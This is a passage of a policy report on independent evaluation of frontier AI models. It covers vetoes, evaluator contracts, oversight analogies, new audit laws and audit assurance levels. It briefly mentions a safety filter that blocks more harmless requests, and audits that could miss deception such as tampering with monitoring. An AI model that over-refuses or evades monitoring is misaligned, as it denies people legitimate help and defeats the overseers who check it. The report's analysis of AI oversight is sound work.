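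The NSA has good reason to hide its test questions, since developers could train their models to answer them. But unless the government publishes at least the standard and the result, a clearance justifies only slightly more confidence than the developer's own word.

### The European alternative

The European Union has a clearer legal basis for acting against a model. The AI Act gives the AI Office the right to evaluate models and lets the European Commission require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

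Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have ordered any model off the market since then. Its best-known intervention came earlier, when Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April. The newsletter techieray reports that the Commission relied on developers' existing cybersecurity duties and supported a staged release. Anthropic had already chosen to limit access, so this shows little about what the Commission would do if a developer resisted.

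A developer does not need the European Commission's approval before putting a model on the market, so the Commission cannot veto a launch. A dangerous model could be in use for weeks while officials gathered evidence. The US government acted within three days of a launch. But a European developer or customer can read in the law what the Commission may demand and how to contest it.

### What a veto leaves out

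With a veto, a bad evaluation result would have consequences, which it often doesn't when evaluation is voluntary. The Commerce Department removed two models in an evening. Anthropic then trained a better filter in under three weeks, though the new filter also blocks more harmless requests.

The power to block releases does not make a reviewer competent or independent. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the new tests, has lost a third of its staff under this administration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check the work.

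A separate rule is also needed to require published reasons. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with compulsory disclosure and court review. Tillipman would publish a common testing method and keep the details of threats in a classified annex. Her proposal and the proposal for independent assessors would improve an evaluation whether or not the evaluator could block a release. Without them, a veto would mostly increase people's trust in the result.

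## What can an evaluator without a veto do to avoid lending false reassurance?

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it starts work, when the developer wants an outside test to mention at launch and has not yet seen a result it would like to hide. Once the evaluator has accepted access and found something embarrassing, the evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill. So it makes sense to settle the terms first, though most of them mean giving up money, time or access.

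### Terms to settle before the test

The most valuable term an evaluator can negotiate is a right to publish. If the developer can decide whether to publish after seeing the results, the public will mostly hear good news. The evaluator need not publish everything. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece summarised by UK AISI, recommends stating an evaluation's purpose and methods clearly while withholding sensitive test data and details of jailbreaks. Insisting on a right to publish can lose the evaluator access, as the 2026 negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI showed. Buck Shlegeris adds that reports that let readers compare developers put more pressure on companies to behave well, but also give companies more to lose by sharing information.

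An evaluator can stop readers from generalising too far by stating what it did not test. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. It might examine the best-known model while a riskier one runs inside the company, or approve a configuration before the company loosens a filter. Stating these limits takes only a few lines, but it makes the evaluator's work look less impressive, which matters if the evaluator needs clients or donors.

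Those caveats do little for people who read only the developer's summary. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, for example, left out METR's warning about oversight. A contract could allow the developer to cite an evaluation only in an agreed sentence that includes the main limitation. For Mythos 5.1, that sentence might have been "METR, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, agreed that the risk was low." The contract could also bar the developer from citing a finding once the model or its safeguards change substantially. But some developers would then stop mentioning evaluators, and journalists could still describe the findings however they liked.

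The evaluator could ask for a minimum number of days with the final version before the deployment decision, and for a chance to check any repairs. This would make it less likely that a developer cites a review that came too late to influence anything. Developers will resist the request because it may delay a launch. An easier precaution is to write down before testing which results would be worrying, so that a bad result is harder to excuse afterwards.

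Independent funding removes an evaluator's fear of losing the next contract. Paying the same fee whatever the result does not, because the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. There are not many more than six leading AI developers, and an evaluator with six equal clients would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. It would therefore need income from elsewhere, though donors and governments also have preferences.

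Finally, the agreement could let the evaluator announce when a developer refuses or withdraws access, so that readers do not have to guess why it is silent. When an auditor resigns or is dismissed, an American listed company must disclose this within days, along with certain disagreements, and the auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An evaluator that does not want to go that far can at least say what it could not assess. Developers may be less willing to offer partial access if every refusal is made public.

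### A reviewer that the government must answer

A duty to respond to a review makes it harder for a decision-maker to welcome it and then ignore its findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot ground an aircraft or fine a railway. The NTSB tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that it "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

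The Secretary of Transportation, however, must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*, the Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none. The Secretary must also give a timetable for what the department adopts and reasons for what it refuses. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) sets a 30-day deadline for urgent recommendations and requires regular updates on open recommendations. Airlines and manufacturers do not have to reply, although the board asks them to.

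The NTSB's recommendations had an acceptance rate of 82.2 per cent in 2008, according to its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), and the rate had stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent since 1988. Figures this steady look like cumulative totals, which would hide a bad year.

The definition is also generous. The NTSB seems to calculate the rate by dividing the number of acceptable responses by the total of acceptable and unacceptable ones. Its figures for the Coast Guard from January 2009 list 815 acceptable responses and 308 unacceptable ones, which gives 73 per cent. This leaves out another 114 recommendations, most of which the board had reconsidered, replaced or found no longer applicable. The 815 include 151 cases in which the Coast Guard did something different that the board accepted, and 22 in which it had only promised to act. The Coast Guard had done what the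 board recommended, or more, in the other 642 cases, which is 52 per cent of all 1,237 recommendations.

That is still a lot for a body that can only recommend, although some agencies would have made the changes anyway after a fatal accident. The board keeps a recommendation open until the board itself decides the response is good enough. AI evaluators could do something similar without any new law by publishing a list of their recommendations and marking which ones the developer had carried out. Someone would have to maintain the list for years, and a 90-day deadline would be too long for models that developers replace every few months.

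### Warning Congress about weapons it may buy anyway

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the Pentagon in 1983 to find out whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon generally cannot begin full production of a major weapon until the director has reported to Congress, but it may go ahead even if the report is damning.

The Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, shows what such reports can and can't do. The test office warned for years that the ship was unlikely to survive in serious combat, but the Navy kept ordering more. In 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, cut the planned fleet from 52 to 32 and questioned whether the ship could survive against an advanced enemy. Tight budgets also encouraged the cut, and the Navy eventually ordered 35. In 2023 it retired one of them, the USS *Sioux City*, less than five years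 after it entered service.

The test office probably improved the decision only a little, but it did not give false reassurance. Any member of Congress who voted for the ships could have read that they might not survive a battle. An AI evaluator that can publish on time might also avoid giving false reassurance, even if the developer never takes its advice.

The office's legal status has not prevented cuts to its staff. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. It can still report to Congress, but it has fewer people to gather the findings.

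### Nine resignations at Axon

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a 12-member AI ethics board that could only advise. It had some influence for several years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

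In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of Taser-armed drones, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced a much larger plan to install such drones in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings, a use the board had never considered. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board.

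On 6 June nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned and published their reasons. Axon halted its Taser drone project at about the same time, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations must have added to the pressure on the company, though the plan had alarmed many other people too.

The halt was temporary. In 2023 Axon bought a Belgian drone maker and said it was still exploring robots with "less-lethal" weapons, although it had not sold an armed drone. It had set up a new advisory council led by an Axon executive. The Markup found no public reports from the council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website.

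Axon later returned to facial recognition too. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. The old board might have delayed the trial or at least published its objections. But the technology had improved since 2019, and the company might have changed its mind anyway.

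### When to leave

An evaluator should expect a developer to reject some of its advice. Axon's board stayed after earlier rejections, and its members left only when the company also broke its promise to consult them. Staying does more good than leaving as long as the developer still acts on some findings, or the evaluator can tell the public things that nobody else could. If neither is true, staying does little except make the developer look more credible.

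It can also refuse a particular job instead of publishing results it doesn't trust, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.

A threat to leave works only if the departure would hurt the developer. If the evaluator leaves quietly, the developer can go on citing its earlier work. The evaluator should also explain why it left. In the earlier example, the review flagged 240 of 1,000 models, and 160 of those were unsafe. If an evaluator publicly quits over every model it flags and no others, the chance that a model it has left is unsafe is 67 per cent. If it also drops one in ten of the remaining models because it is short of staff, and never gives a reason, that chance falls to 52 per cent.

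The developer must also be unable to find an equally credible replacement. Axon announced its new council about three months after the resignations, and a police chief who heard that the company had independent advisers might not have noticed the difference. Few organisations can do what METR does, so METR's departure would be harder to disguise. But a large consultancy could supply a well-known name even if its tests were weaker. Evaluators could make replacing one of them harder by agreeing not to accept a job before asking the previous evaluator why it left.

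### What the new laws require

Ryan Calo, one of the nine members who left Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". Several laws and one bill now contain some of the terms that evaluators otherwise have to negotiate.

Illinois has gone furthest among the US states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois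 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

But the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A developer with lax standards could pass, and readers might take the result to mean its models are safe. California and New York also considered requiring audits, but neither state's final law does, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

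| Law | Status | What it gives evaluators or readers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | Any duty to have an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Any duty to have an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits and published reports | A minimum standard for the company's safety framework |
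| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | An expectation that outside evaluators test the most capable models, with exceptions | A clear definition of the access they should get |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | Introduced in July 2026; in a House committee in early September | Regular access, stated limits and a duty to respond | A public version of the developer's response |

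Under the European code, a developer need not use outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for evaluators and found no qualified ones. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the full list of terms. It would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was enough. The Act would also prohibit developers from knowingly giving a false impression of how much outsiders had contributed to their risk assessments.

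The verifier would also have to decide both whether a company had kept its own rules and whether safeguards were adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is partly a question of values. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could then suspend the model, so the verifier would have no veto.

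The bill's main weakness is that the public could learn that a verifier had found a serious problem without learning whether anyone had fixed it. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report, but it would not have to publish its own response or the verifier's opinion of that response, which would go to the government. The developer would also still choose its verifier from those with a licence.

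CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's audits. The sponsors want one national standard, and the bill would override state laws on auditing, according to BillTrack50's summary, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the bill passed before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

### How much an audit can establish

Even a compulsory audit can be shallow. Brundage, who also resigned from Axon's board, and his colleagues designed their four assurance levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their very rough estimates.

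| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system and some internal information | Hidden systems, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | At least several months, with internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
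| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware and by surprise inspection | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are terrible. The levels would still prevent some false reassurance, because "a level 1 audit found no serious problems" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "independent experts tested the model".

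An audit's level should not depend on its length alone. METR's work at Anthropic lasted about as long as a level 2 audit, but METR had to trust many of the company's records, whereas a level 2 auditor should base its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be feasible by the middle of the year, and level 3 possibly by early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

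### Questions to ask about an "independently tested" model

- Who chose the evaluator, and who paid it?
- Did it test the version now on sale, with the same safeguards?
- How long did it have, and did it finish before the developer decided to release the model?
- Which risks did it leave out?
- How much of its evidence came from the developer?
- Could it publish without the developer's consent, and what did the developer remove?
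- What did it recommend, and does it think the developer has done enough?
- What result would have delayed the release?
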